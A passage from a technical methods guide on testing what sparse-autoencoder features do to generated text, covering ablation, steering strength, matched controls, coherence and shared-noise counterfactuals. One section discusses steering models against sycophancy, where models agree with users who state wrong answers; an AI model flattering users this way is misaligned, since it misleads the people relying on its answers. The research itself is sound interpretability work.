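Self-repair matters most when the prediction comes from the logit lens, which measures only the direct effect. The fall in probability from 0.06 to 0.03 is a drop of about 0.7 logits. If the logit lens gave that figure and later components reversed 70% of the drop, the probability would fall only to about 0.049, and the predicted loss would shrink from 1.2 to about 0.45 per 1,000 tokens. A probability measured by running the ablated model already includes self-repair at that position, so it needs no further adjustment.

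It is also unclear how far these results apply to SAE features, since work on self-repair has mostly studied layers, heads and neurons. In one experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), jointly ablating nine features at the last position of the prompt cut accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating equally active control features left it at 93.6% on average. Any compensation for the loss of the nine features was too weak to maintain accuracy. On other combinations of task and SAE, the drop was as small as 4.3 points.

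### The same construction in other words

Some of the lost *which*-clauses may come back as clauses with "that", and others as separate sentences.

In the invented example, suppose the model writes six extra clauses with "that" for every ten *which*-clauses the ablation removes. The text then loses 0.48 relative clauses per 1,000 tokens instead of 1.2. If the model normally writes 12 relative clauses of all kinds per 1,000 tokens, they become 4% rarer, while "which" becomes 20% rarer. Both figures are correct, but a claim that the feature controls syntax depends on the 4% drop in relative clauses of all kinds.

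### How one changed token alters the rest

So far, each token has counted only for itself, but a changed token is also part of the input for all later ones. For an intervention at a single position, the expected change in any measured property $M$ of the finished text is

$$\Delta E[M] = \sum_w \Delta P(w)\, E[M \mid w]$$

where $E[M \mid w]$ is the average of $M$ over texts that continue from token $w$. If $M$ is the number of "which" in the text, this comes to $\Delta p$ times a multiplier $m$. The multiplier is the difference between the average count in texts that have "which" at this position and in texts that have something else there.

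The simple estimate assumes that $m = 1$. If the model tends to avoid repeating itself, a text without "which" here will have more of them later, and $m$ is below 1. If an early "which" sets a formal tone that the model keeps up, $m$ is above 1. With $m$ at 0.5, the predicted loss of 1.2 per 1,000 tokens becomes 0.6, and with $m$ at 2 it becomes 2.4. (For an ablation that stays on throughout, the sum still works position by position, if the ablated model writes the text up to each position and the intact model finishes it.)

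Researchers can estimate $m$ by forcing alternative tokens and sampling many continuations of each. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced a version of this procedure in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to study a model's final answers. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one response to a question. At each position in the response, they generated 30 continuations from every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They used another model to extract the final answers, then looked for positions where the distribution of answers suddenly changed. They called the tokens that caused these changes "forking tokens".

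In one response identifying an actress, the model's most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until it wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In other cases, the likely answer changed at tokens that seem to carry no content. In one maths problem, it depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

How often this happened depended on the task. With 30 questions per task, 63% of responses had at least one such change when the model had to join the last letters of four names, and 43% did on multiple-choice knowledge questions. None did when the model tracked a coin through a series of flips. The figure for short stories was 7%, but each story had to end with one of two given sentences and only the choice of ending counted, so this figure doesn't show how much the prose before the ending changed.

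Two texts can diverge completely after one changed token, even when they share the same random draws. These forks make individual texts differ more, but they don't necessarily change an average. If losing a "which" sends some texts towards a formal topic and as many towards a casual one, the texts will look very different while the mean rate of relative clauses stays the same. An effect on style grows only if the changed tokens consistently move the measured property in one direction.

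### The first token and the length of reasoning

In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which write out their working before they answer. They consistently found that the working tends to be long when it opens with "Okay" or "Alright" and short when it opens with "To" or "First". This is also true when researchers force the opening, so the first token influences the length.

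The obvious explanation is that "Okay" leads to a different second sentence, which leads to a different third. To test this, Liu and colleagues took existing responses, changed only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens the same, and let the model continue. The table gives the average number of further reasoning tokens on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Long opening kept | Changed to "First" | Short opening kept | Changed to "Okay" |
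|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 666 | 47 | 235 |

The shortened responses were nearly as accurate, so the edit had not simply broken the reasoning. The effect was much weaker on programming problems, where changing a long opening to a short one cut the remaining length by only 5 to 13%.

Liu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities under two different first tokens, position by position along the same text. Since the text in between was identical, the models must have been using the first token itself much later. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69 to 82% of the total difference. When they stopped the model from attending to the first token at sensitive positions, the gap in length between texts starting with "First" and texts starting with "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96%. Blocking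 attention to the first token at every third position shrank the gap less, even though this affected more positions.

Another experiment kept the first token but sampled from the other opening's probabilities at the sensitive positions. Using the probabilities for "Okay" in a text that began with "First" made the reasoning 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. Changing the probabilities at a small share of positions can therefore alter a property of the whole text, even though an average over all positions would make the changes look minor.

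All three models were trained on output from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so other families may behave differently. Length is also easier to change than clause structure, because a single decision to recheck the answer can add hundreds of tokens. Still, the result shows how a small next-token effect could matter. Suppose steering a feature moves 10 percentage points of probability from "First" to "Okay" at the start, and responses that open with "Okay" are 1,000 tokens longer. The average response becomes 100 tokens longer, even though the feature did nothing after the first token. The longer responses will also contain more of every common word, so it is better to count "which" per 1,000 tokens than per text.

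### Features that act at a distance

Some features have little effect on the next token but a large effect on a later one. A well-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a set of Anthropic case studies that use attribution graphs. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

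When Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit", the last word of a poem's second line, back through the model, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break before that line. They then suppressed both features and strengthened one for "green" at different positions in turn. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. A researcher who tested the "rabbit" feature there by its effect on the next token, the first word of the second line, could easily have concluded that the feature did nothing. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

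Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for two kinds of planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that fits the word.

In their simplest test, a model that has planned the word "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is" should first write "an". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" on over 80% of the prompts that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely on prompts where the model had failed. Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that required "a", the more common article. Amplifying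 random active features gave no improvement.

Rhymes require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines. At the end of each line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and injected those for a different one. The larger models then ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning, and it is fairly successful given that the 14-billion-parameter model found a correct rhyme only about 60% of the time without steering.

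Backward planning was mostly absent. The steered lines had different words in the middle. To test whether those words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the steered model fill it in. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines. The feature had changed the wording of the whole line without making it lead up to the new ending. Clause counts would differ between the two sets of lines, but the difference would be a side effect of the rhyme.

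Other studies of couplets mostly agree that model size matters. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 2 9B towards a rhyme can also change the words before it. But *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) intervened at the line break in smaller open models, across 8,640 generated lines, and found no effect on the rhyme. Those models choose the rhyme only when they reach it. Replacing activations directly at the line break, without using features, also had no effect.

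A feature of this kind doesn't have to be active on the words it affects. Researchers can't identify one just by finding information about a later word, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions where they can read the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the activations changes it.

For relative clauses, the equivalent would be a feature at the start of a sentence that makes a long, nested sentence more likely. Ablating it might leave the next word unchanged but still remove a "which" fifteen tokens later, so the expected-rate calculation would predict no loss. Researchers can check for this before generating any text by ablating the feature at one position in a fixed text and recording the probability of "which" at each later position. This test detects effects that pass through attention, as in the first-token experiment, but not those that depend on the model writing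 different words in between.

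## Choosing matched prompts and intervening while the model writes

Recording a model's probabilities along a fixed text does not show what the model would write. To find that out, researchers have to let it write two sets of texts, changing either the model or the prompts between sets and keeping the other the same.

### Altered models and paired prompts

In the altered-model design, the model continues each prompt twice, once intact and once with the feature ablated or steered. Only the intervention and sampling noise differ between the runs, so the intervention causes any consistent difference between the texts. That difference may still have little to do with the property in the feature's label, because the intervention may change many later features or push activations into states that ordinary text never produces. Steering strongly in almost any direction also damages the prose.

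In the paired-prompt design, researchers leave the model unchanged and write pairs of prompts that differ only in what activates the feature. One prompt could be "Describe the bridge, which opened in 1932." and the other "Describe the bridge. It opened in 1932." If the "which" feature is active only on the first, researchers can check whether the texts that follow it contain more relative clauses. The activations stay in their normal range, so the result applies to ordinary use, as monitoring requires. But the difference between the prompts can also affect the text through other parts of the model. Models tend to imitate their prompts, and the imitation may not depend on this feature.

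Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, used prompts of this kind to label features in a small Gemma 2 model. A language model wrote variants of a prompt with the same sentence structure but different content, and Birardi recorded each feature's activation on every variant. Birardi calls this validation correlational and leaves ablation to future work. For a syntactic feature, the variants should instead keep the content and change the structure.

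Combining the two designs gives stronger evidence than either alone. Researchers ablate the feature under both prompts of each pair and check whether the gap in rates between the prompts shrinks. The rates below are invented and are given in relative clauses per 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Prompt with a *which*-clause | Prompt without one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| "Which" feature ablated | 11 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
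| Unrelated feature ablated | 13.5 | 9.5 | 4 |

Here, about 60% of the prompt's effect depends on the "which" feature. Ablating the unrelated feature makes relative clauses slightly rarer for all the prompts but doesn't change the gap between them.

Paired prompts can also help distinguish steering that reduces sycophancy from steering that simply makes a model contradict the user. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered two models against sycophancy on 64 facts. Each fact had one prompt in which the user states a wrong answer and a matching prompt in which the user is right. On the wrong-user prompts, steering raised the score for correct answers in both models under both scoring methods, so these prompts alone would have made all four cases look like successes. In three of the four, steering also lowered the score when the user was right, as one would expect if it simply made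 the model contradict the user.

The "which" feature could similarly be a feature for legal prose. If so, steering it should add legal vocabulary and relative clauses to recipes but change contracts very little. A feature for relative clauses should add them to both without changing the vocabulary.

### Which prompts to use

A prompt affects the topic, tone and style of the text that follows, which can hide a feature's effect. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore used neutral prefixes, short openings that barely constrain what comes next, such as "Once upon a time," and "The news mentioned". For each feature, they drew five prefixes from a pool of 50, generated 30 tokens from each with and without steering, and averaged the scores so that the result didn't depend on a single wording. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several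 passes, but they steered ordinary models in the same way for comparison.

These prefixes are neutral in topic but not in syntax. Nearly half of them end in "that", as in "Research suggests that", so the model starts writing inside a subordinate clause. A complete first sentence or a plain title would be better for a study of clause structure.

The texts would also have to be much longer. Five continuations of 30 tokens are enough to see whether a topic appears, but at the hypothetical rate of 6 uses of "which" per 1,000 tokens, those 150 tokens would contain fewer than one use on average.

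Prompts must also leave room for the property to appear. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, point out that a question about an integral is not a fair test of steering towards unicorns, because the correct answer has nothing to do with them. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts about poetry, travel, science and other subjects. One prompt introduces a haiku, which suits steering towards snow or coffee but would be a poor choice for relative clauses, because a haiku has little room for them.

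The prompts should cover several genres because a feature's activity varies with the kind of text. Researchers should report the effect for each genre, since an average can hide an effect that appears in only one. They should also test on new prompts, not the ones they used to find the feature or choose its strength. Otherwise the test may only confirm a peculiarity of the earlier prompts.

In the paired-prompt design, the two prompts should have the same number of tokens and the same layout, including, for chat models, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A longer prompt, or one with a bulleted list, can change the length and format of the answer, and both affect clause counts. Raj kept each model's own markers and always began steering at the start of the answer.

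Finally, researchers should run the SAE over the unsteered texts to check that the feature is active while the model writes. If it never is, there is nothing to ablate, and a null result doesn't show what the feature does when it is active. A feature that is active on one set of prompts may not be active on another. Birardi's method keeps only features that meet its criteria on at least 60% of the prompt variants, and it failed completely when the original prompt was in French and the variants were in English.

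### Ways to change the feature

Most interventions set the feature's activation $f_i$ to a new value at each position. They differ in what they do at positions where the feature was inactive, which are most positions for a sparse feature.

| Intervention | New value | Where the feature was inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | No change |
| Mean ablation | Its average on ordinary text | A small push |
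| Clamping | A fixed value $c$ | The feature switches on at strength $c$ |
| Scaling | $\lambda f_i$ | No change |
| Adding | $f_i + c$ | The same push as everywhere else |

Zero ablation is usually the better way to remove an SAE feature. Suppose the feature is active at 4% of positions, with an average strength of 5 when active. Its mean over all positions is 0.2, so mean ablation would add a weak version of the feature to the other 96% of positions. Mean ablation makes more sense for neurons and attention heads, whose outputs are rarely zero.

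Scaling strengthens the feature only where it is already active, so it suits the question of whether the feature controls how often the model writes a relative clause where one is possible. Clamping and adding also strengthen the feature where a relative clause would be ungrammatical, so they are more likely to damage the text.

Researchers often multiply a feature by a negative number, which goes well beyond removing it. To turn Spanish output into English, Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, a change three times as large as setting them to zero. In their Dallas example, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. SAE and transcoder features are never negative on their own, so these edits push them far outside their normal range.

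### Layers and positions

An SAE's features come from the activations at one layer, so researchers change them there. Directions from contrasting examples can be computed at any layer, so researchers have to choose one. Raj tried every layer on separate validation questions, searched more finely around the best one, and chose the layer with the largest combined effect when steering up and down. The best layers were near the middle in three models and somewhat later in the fourth.

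Researchers must also decide whether to intervene on the prompt. The model keeps using the prompt's activations as it writes, so changing them can change how it interprets the request. Steering only the generated positions confines the change to the writing. Luo and colleagues did this, as did Raj. Hanna and colleagues intervened at every position, including those in the prompt, except the marker that opens the text.

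Researchers can easily overlook the last token of the prompt, but they should include it in the intervention because the model computes the probabilities for the first word of its answer at that position. An intervention that begins one position later can't affect the first word, even though the choice between "Okay" and "First" can change the length of everything that follows. The model may also plan the coming sentence at the last prompt token. Researchers can run a separate condition that intervenes on the full prompt to see whether that makes a difference.

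### The error left by the SAE

The most direct way to edit a feature is to compute all the SAE's features, change one, and put their weighted sum back into the model in place of the original activation. This also deletes the error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, the part of the activation the SAE failed to capture, so the model may write differently even if nobody changes a feature.

An SAE's error can be larger than the original activation. Bhalla and colleagues divided the size of the error by the size of the activation and got 0.38 for an SAE on Gemma-2 2B and 1.64 for one on GPT-2 Small. If a feature edit has a relative size of 0.1 and is at right angles to an error of 0.38, the total change has a relative size of 0.39, and nearly all of it comes from the SAE's error.

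Wang and colleagues measured how substituting the reconstruction changed the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the correct tokens. The substitution raised the loss in ordinary language models, but sometimes lowered it when made in the early layers of diffusion models. Bhalla and colleagues found that texts written from unedited reconstructions were generally about as coherent as normal ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a text can remain coherent while its comma rate falls by a fifth.

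There are two ways to correct for the error. One is to add an unedited-reconstruction arm, a condition with its own set of texts in which the model writes with the SAE's reconstruction in place but no feature changed. The difference between this arm and the edited one is due to the edit. However, both arms use a slightly damaged model, and the feature may have a different effect in the intact model.

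The other is to restore the error term after the edit. If $f_i'$ is the feature's new value and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}'$ is the edited reconstruction, then

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}' + \boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \mathbf{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The reconstruction cancels out, leaving the original activation plus the change in one feature. If that change is zero, the model is identical to the intact one. Wang and colleagues steered in this additive way. Restoring the error is usually better and makes the extra arm unnecessary, but the error may contain some of the information that the feature is supposed to represent, and that information survives the ablation. A weak effect may therefore mean that the SAE captured only part of what the model uses.

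### Setting the strength

A steering coefficient alone doesn't show how strong an edit is, because activations differ in size between layers and models. When Bhalla and colleagues kept the coefficient constant across the layers of GPT-2 Small, the size of the edit relative to the activation still varied. They conclude that the strength needs tuning for each method, model and layer.

Raj reports a relative strength,

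$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha\mathbf{v} \rVert}{r}$$

where $r$ is the average size of an unsteered activation at that layer. At $\eta = 0.1$, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. This makes settings easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether a feature ever reaches such a strength by itself. Bhalla and colleagues set an SAE feature to a multiple of the largest activation of any feature at that position, so with a multiple above 1, the chosen feature always dominates. For a claim about ordinary writing, a better scale is the feature's own range. Doubling it where it is active, or raising it to the highest value it reaches on natural text, stays close to what the model normally does.

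Luo and colleagues set the intervention strength using only neutral prompts, so they could not tune it towards the result they hoped for. Testing a range of strengths is more informative than testing one, because an effect that grows steadily from low strengths is better evidence than one that appears only at the highest, where the text may be becoming incoherent.

### Control interventions

A control intervention has to be as strong as the real one, and the difficulty lies in deciding what "equally strong" means.

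**Random features matched for activation** are other features from the same SAE, like the controls Cho and colleagues used for next-token effects. They suit ablation and scaling best. If they are active about as often as the feature under test, intervening on them changes the text at a similar number of positions. Some will also affect style, so a single control feature is not enough.

To make a **norm-matched random direction**, researchers draw a random vector and rescale it to the length of the steering vector. This takes little compute, but a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any particular direction, and the model may hardly respond to it. Beating such a control may show only that the model is sensitive to the feature's direction.

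**Label-shuffled directions** are a control for directions computed from pairs of contrasting examples. For each pair, researchers swap the positive and negative examples with probability one half, then compute the direction as usual. The control uses the same examples and procedure as the original direction, but its labels are inconsistent. This control doesn't apply to a single SAE feature, which has no labels to shuffle.

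**Directions matched for off-target KL divergence.** The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For next-token probabilities $P$ before an intervention and $Q$ after it,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. "Off-target" means researchers average it over prompts unrelated to the behaviour under test. They then adjust the strength of each control until it changes the model's output on those prompts as much as the real direction does. Luo and colleagues matched every direction to a value between 0.09 and 0.11. A value of 0.1 corresponds to shifting an even choice between two tokens to about 71 to 29. Raj used 48 prompts from other behaviours and accepted a match within 10%, which was possible for about 95% of the controls.

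Luo and colleagues justify matching KL instead of length with an approximation for small interventions. If $c$ is the strength, $\mathbf{v}$ the direction and $\kappa$ the off-target KL, then

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}F\mathbf{v}, \qquad \Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\nabla s}{\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{\top}F\mathbf{v}}}$$

The matrix $F$ describes how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to a push in each direction, and $\Delta s$ is the change in the measured behaviour $s$. Two vectors of the same length can disturb the output by very different amounts because their values of $\mathbf{v}^{\top}F\mathbf{v}$ differ. Fixing $\kappa$ makes the total disturbance equal, so the comparison depends on how much of that disturbance changes $s$.

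Off-target prompts are hard to find for a syntactic feature, because nearly all prose has places for a relative clause. Lists and tables have few, but a control whose strength is matched on tables may be far too strong or too weak in prose. Matching on ordinary prose is simpler. The control then disturbs next-word predictions as much as the feature does, and the experiment tests whether it also changes the number of relative clauses.

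Even well-matched controls can have sizeable effects. Luo and colleagues tested a direction against sycophancy in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, measuring the difference in logits between two answers. The real direction raised this difference by 4.23. At the same KL divergence, 320 random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much, though none raised it as much as the real one. Without this control, researchers would have credited the whole 4.23 to the direction.

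Label-shuffled directions were harder to beat, and 4 of 320 exceeded the real direction. All four pointed largely the same way as the real one, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5. This happens because the differences within the pairs share a component. Random signs cancel only part of it, leaving a positive or negative remainder, and rescaling the result to full strength enlarges that remainder. Adding more pairs doesn't necessarily help, because the rest of the vector shrinks as fast as the remainder does. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside the comparison, which requires no further runs of the model.

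The average effect of many shuffled controls can also be misleading. About half of them point partly towards the real direction and half partly away from it, so their effects can cancel out even when each is large. Raj found that all three kinds of control had average effects close to zero, but this would be likely for shuffled directions even if their individual effects were large. Comparing the real effect with the distribution of individual control effects is more informative.

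*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows why comparing steered outputs only with those of the intact model is not enough. The experiment produced 2,400 outputs from an OLMo model, using 100 matched seeds, four conditions and six strengths. At one strength, steering in a random direction lowered the rate of the SOCIAL category by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Steering against the category lowered the rate by about 24 points compared with no steering, but by 17.8 compared with the random direction. Steering towards it raised the rate by about 17 points compared with no steering and by 23.7 compared with the random direction. The experiment used only one random direction, which the paper calls a limited control, since another might have changed the rate by a different amount or in the opposite direction.

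Generating long texts for hundreds of controls takes a lot of compute. Raj used 20 controls of each kind per setting, which is a reasonable number for long texts too. Researchers can measure next-token probabilities for several hundred more to check that those 20 are typical.

### The trade-off between success and coherence

Stronger steering produces more of the intended property until the text becomes incoherent. Bhalla and colleagues measured this trade-off in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B. They steered towards ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and New York, and let the model write 30 tokens after each prompt. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic's word appeared. Another language model rated the text's coherence, based on its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. These ratings correlated with those of human readers at 0.71 to 0.94, depending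 on the model.

They compared SAE features with several other ways of steering, including the logit lens used in reverse, which edits an activation to raise the score of a chosen word. As steering strength rose, success increased and then levelled off, while coherence fell. The logit lens and its trained variant, the tuned lens, succeeded about 50 to 60% of the time while keeping coherence within one point of the unsteered average. SAE features and the other methods generally did worse. Asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the steering methods.

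When a study counts syntactic structures, incoherent text can look like a successful intervention. At moderate strength, an SAE feature for yoga made Gemma-2 2B describe "a yoga class in a tree". At the highest strength, the model wrote "It is a sequence that is a sequence that is a sequence". A program that counts relative clauses would find one every few words, which would look like an enormous effect. Researchers studying the "which" feature could easily get similar text and mistake the high count for confirmation.

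Perplexity does not reliably catch this failure. Once a phrase has repeated several times, another repetition is easy to predict, so the text gets a low perplexity, which normally indicates fluent writing. Bhalla and colleagues found that perplexity did not follow their coherence ratings and gave it little weight. It is better to count repeated phrases and rate coherence as well.

Researchers should therefore report the clause rate and the coherence at every strength, and decide in advance how much loss of coherence they will accept. Bhalla and colleagues' limit of one rating point is a workable example. Comparing the feature and its controls at equal coherence also helps, because edits of equal size can reduce coherence by different amounts. In that study, even the smallest edits with the two lens methods clearly lowered coherence, while coherence fell more gradually with the other methods.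 The texts were only 30 tokens long, so a strength that kept them coherent may still produce incoherent text over a page.

### The arms of a complete experiment

A full experiment needs the arms below, with the same prompts and decoding settings in each except where the table lists a difference. The arm with a known effect shows that the set-up can detect a change. Luo and colleagues used a direction that switches English text to French, and it passed their strictest test in both models.

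| Arm | What the researchers change | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | Nothing | The normal rate of relative clauses |
| Feature ablated | Set to zero where active, with the error term restored | What the feature contributes at its usual strength |
| Feature strengthened | Scaled or added, at several strengths | Whether the effect grows with strength, and when coherence fails |
| Unedited reconstruction | The SAE's output replaces the activation | The effect of the SAE's error (only needed if the edits leave the error out) |
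| Random features | About 20, matched for activation, ablated or scaled | The effect of changing any similar feature |
| Random directions | About 20, matched for KL divergence | The effect of an equal disturbance to the output |
| Label-shuffled directions | About 20, from the same examples | Whether the labels matter (only for directions computed from pairs) |
| Known effect | A direction that reliably changes the text, such as English to French | Whether the experiment can detect a change |
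| Instruction | The prompt asks for more relative clauses | How far the rate can rise in coherent text |
| Paired prompts, intact model | The prompts differ in what activates the feature | Whether natural activity predicts the text |
| Paired prompts, feature ablated | The same prompts, with the feature set to zero | How much of the gap between prompts depends on the feature |
| Paired prompts, control ablated | The same prompts, with an unrelated feature set to zero | Whether any ablation would shrink the gap |

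## Using the same random draws in both conditions

If the intact model writes two texts from the same prompt, they usually differ, because the program picks each token at random. One may have three more relative clauses than the other by chance, and the same random variation affects any comparison with the ablated model. Researchers can reduce this variation by using the same random numbers in both conditions, so that the two texts stay identical until the intervention changes a token.

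### What a fixed seed does

A computer gets its random numbers from a generator, which turns a starting number called the seed into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

Two runs with the same seed produce the same text only if they compute the same logits, draw random numbers in the same order and use the same rule to turn those numbers into tokens. An intervention changes the logits by design. The other two requirements depend on the software, which can break them without warning.

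### One step of Gumbel-max sampling

In Gumbel-max sampling, the program draws a random number $g_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit $z_v$ and picks the token with the largest total:

$$t = \arg\max_v \,(z_v + T g_v)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The noise $g$ follows the Gumbel distribution, and a program can compute it as $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The program then picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in $g$, so if the program reuses the same noise with a second set of logits, any difference between the two texts comes from the logits.

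Suppose that ablating a feature lowers the probability of a comma from 0.5 to 0.3, raises that of a full stop from 0.3 to 0.5, and leaves that of "and" at 0.2. We can use the logarithms of these probabilities as logits, with a temperature of 1.

| Noise (comma, full stop, "and") | Model | Comma total | Full stop total | "And" total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, −0.2 | Intact | −0.29 | −0.60 | −1.81 | Comma |
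| 0.4, 0.6, −0.2 | Ablated | −0.80 | −0.09 | −1.81 | Full stop |
| 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 | Intact | 0.81 | −1.00 | −1.51 | Comma |
| 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 | Ablated | 0.30 | −0.49 | −1.51 | Comma |

With the first set of noise values, the ablation changes the choice from comma to full stop. With the second, the comma's noise is high enough that both models choose it. Over many draws with shared noise, the two models choose different tokens 23% of the time, compared with 66% if each has its own noise. No way of pairing the draws could bring this below 20%, because the ablation moves that much probability from the comma to the full stop. In this example, whenever the original model chooses a full stop, the ablated model given the same noise does too, because the ablation raises the full stop's probability by the largest factor.

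Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used shared noise to compare different models. Sharing noise changes which texts are paired, but not how likely each model is to write a given text. The average difference between conditions therefore stays the same, but researchers can usually estimate it from fewer texts. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, comparing Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples for the same precision. The reduction was as large as 75% for very similar models, and there was none for very different ones. An ablated model is usually very similar to the intact one, so shared noise should reduce the number of texts needed. But the answers in this test were one letter long, and the reduction may be smaller for a page of prose, where the two texts have many more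 chances to diverge.

Sharing the noise does affect the share of pairs in which one condition beats the other. With shared noise, the comma example has 20% of pairs in which only the ablated model writes a full stop and none in which only the intact model does. With separate noise, those shares are 35% and 15%. The difference is 20 percentage points either way, but reporting only the 35% would make the effect look larger. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that sharing the noise can also change a ranking. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself under separate noise but ranked first alone under shared noise. Researchers who report shares of pairs should therefore say whether the pairs shared their noise.

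### Counterfactual texts

A paired text shows what the model would have written in one particular case without the feature. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) distinguish this kind of counterfactual from an ordinary intervention, which samples new texts from the altered model with no connection to any earlier text. A counterfactual text keeps everything except the alteration the same, including the chance events. Their causal model therefore splits generation into the logits, which the language model computes from the text so far, and the noise, which the intervention leaves unchanged.

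Researchers who generate both texts can simply reuse the noise. If they have only a finished text, they must recover noise that could have produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues do this at each position in three steps:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$.
2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, accepting only values below the winning total.
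3. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get its noise.

If the observed token is the comma and the first draw is 0.81, subtracting the comma's logit of −0.69 gives noise of 1.5, as in the table. Another draw would give different noise that also produces the comma, so one observed text has many possible counterfactuals.

They used this method to check how much several interventions disturb unrelated text. GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens. The researchers then recovered the noise and reused it to generate each counterfactual from an altered model. In GPT2-XL, they used MEMIT, which edits a model's weights to change a single fact, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome and, in a separate edit, koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They also steered Llama towards honesty, steered both models from male towards female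 biographies, and replaced Llama with its instruction-tuned version. They compared the texts using a normalised edit distance, roughly the share of one text that has to change to turn it into the other.

The MEMIT edits disturbed the text least, with an edit distance of 10 to 15%, but their effects varied greatly between pairs. In the random sample of five pairs published for each edit, four were identical and one diverged. After the koala edit, a moth described as native to "south-eastern Mexico" was instead described as native to "south-eastern Switzerland". In the samples for steering and instruction tuning, every pair diverged. A researcher measuring style after a MEMIT edit would find no difference in most pairs and an erratic one in a few. The study also had no control interventions of equal strength, so it can't show how much of the disturbance is specific to each edit.

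Ravfogel and colleagues then tested the Louvre edit on 75 sentences that it should change, all mentioning both Paris and the Louvre. The edit succeeded in 54.6% of the counterfactuals, giving Rome as the location, while the rest still mentioned Paris. The design probably lowers this figure, because the random draws come from sentences in which the model had mostly chosen "Paris" itself, so they tend to make "Paris" likely again. A few prompts, such as "Paris is home to museums such as", also name the city already. Successful edits changed other details too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

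In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) wanted to show students a better version of their own writing that stayed close to the original. They recovered noise from a student's text and replayed it, position by position, while asking a model for a version with a different score. In a Llama model without extra training, replaying the noise raised similarity to the original from 0.31 to 0.56 for summaries and from 0.31 to 0.40 for essays, where 1 means identical.

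McNichols and colleagues then trained the model to follow the scoring rubric. Replaying the noise now raised the essays' similarity from 0.22 to 0.48, but agreement between the requested score and a judging model's score fell from 0.61 to 0.40. As in the Louvre example, noise recovered from a chosen text can limit the change the researchers want. Fresh noise doesn't have this bias, so it is better for testing a feature. They also multiplied the noise by 0.05 or 0.1 to control its influence, whereas a paired test must keep the multiplier equal to the temperature.

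### Another sampler gives another counterfactual

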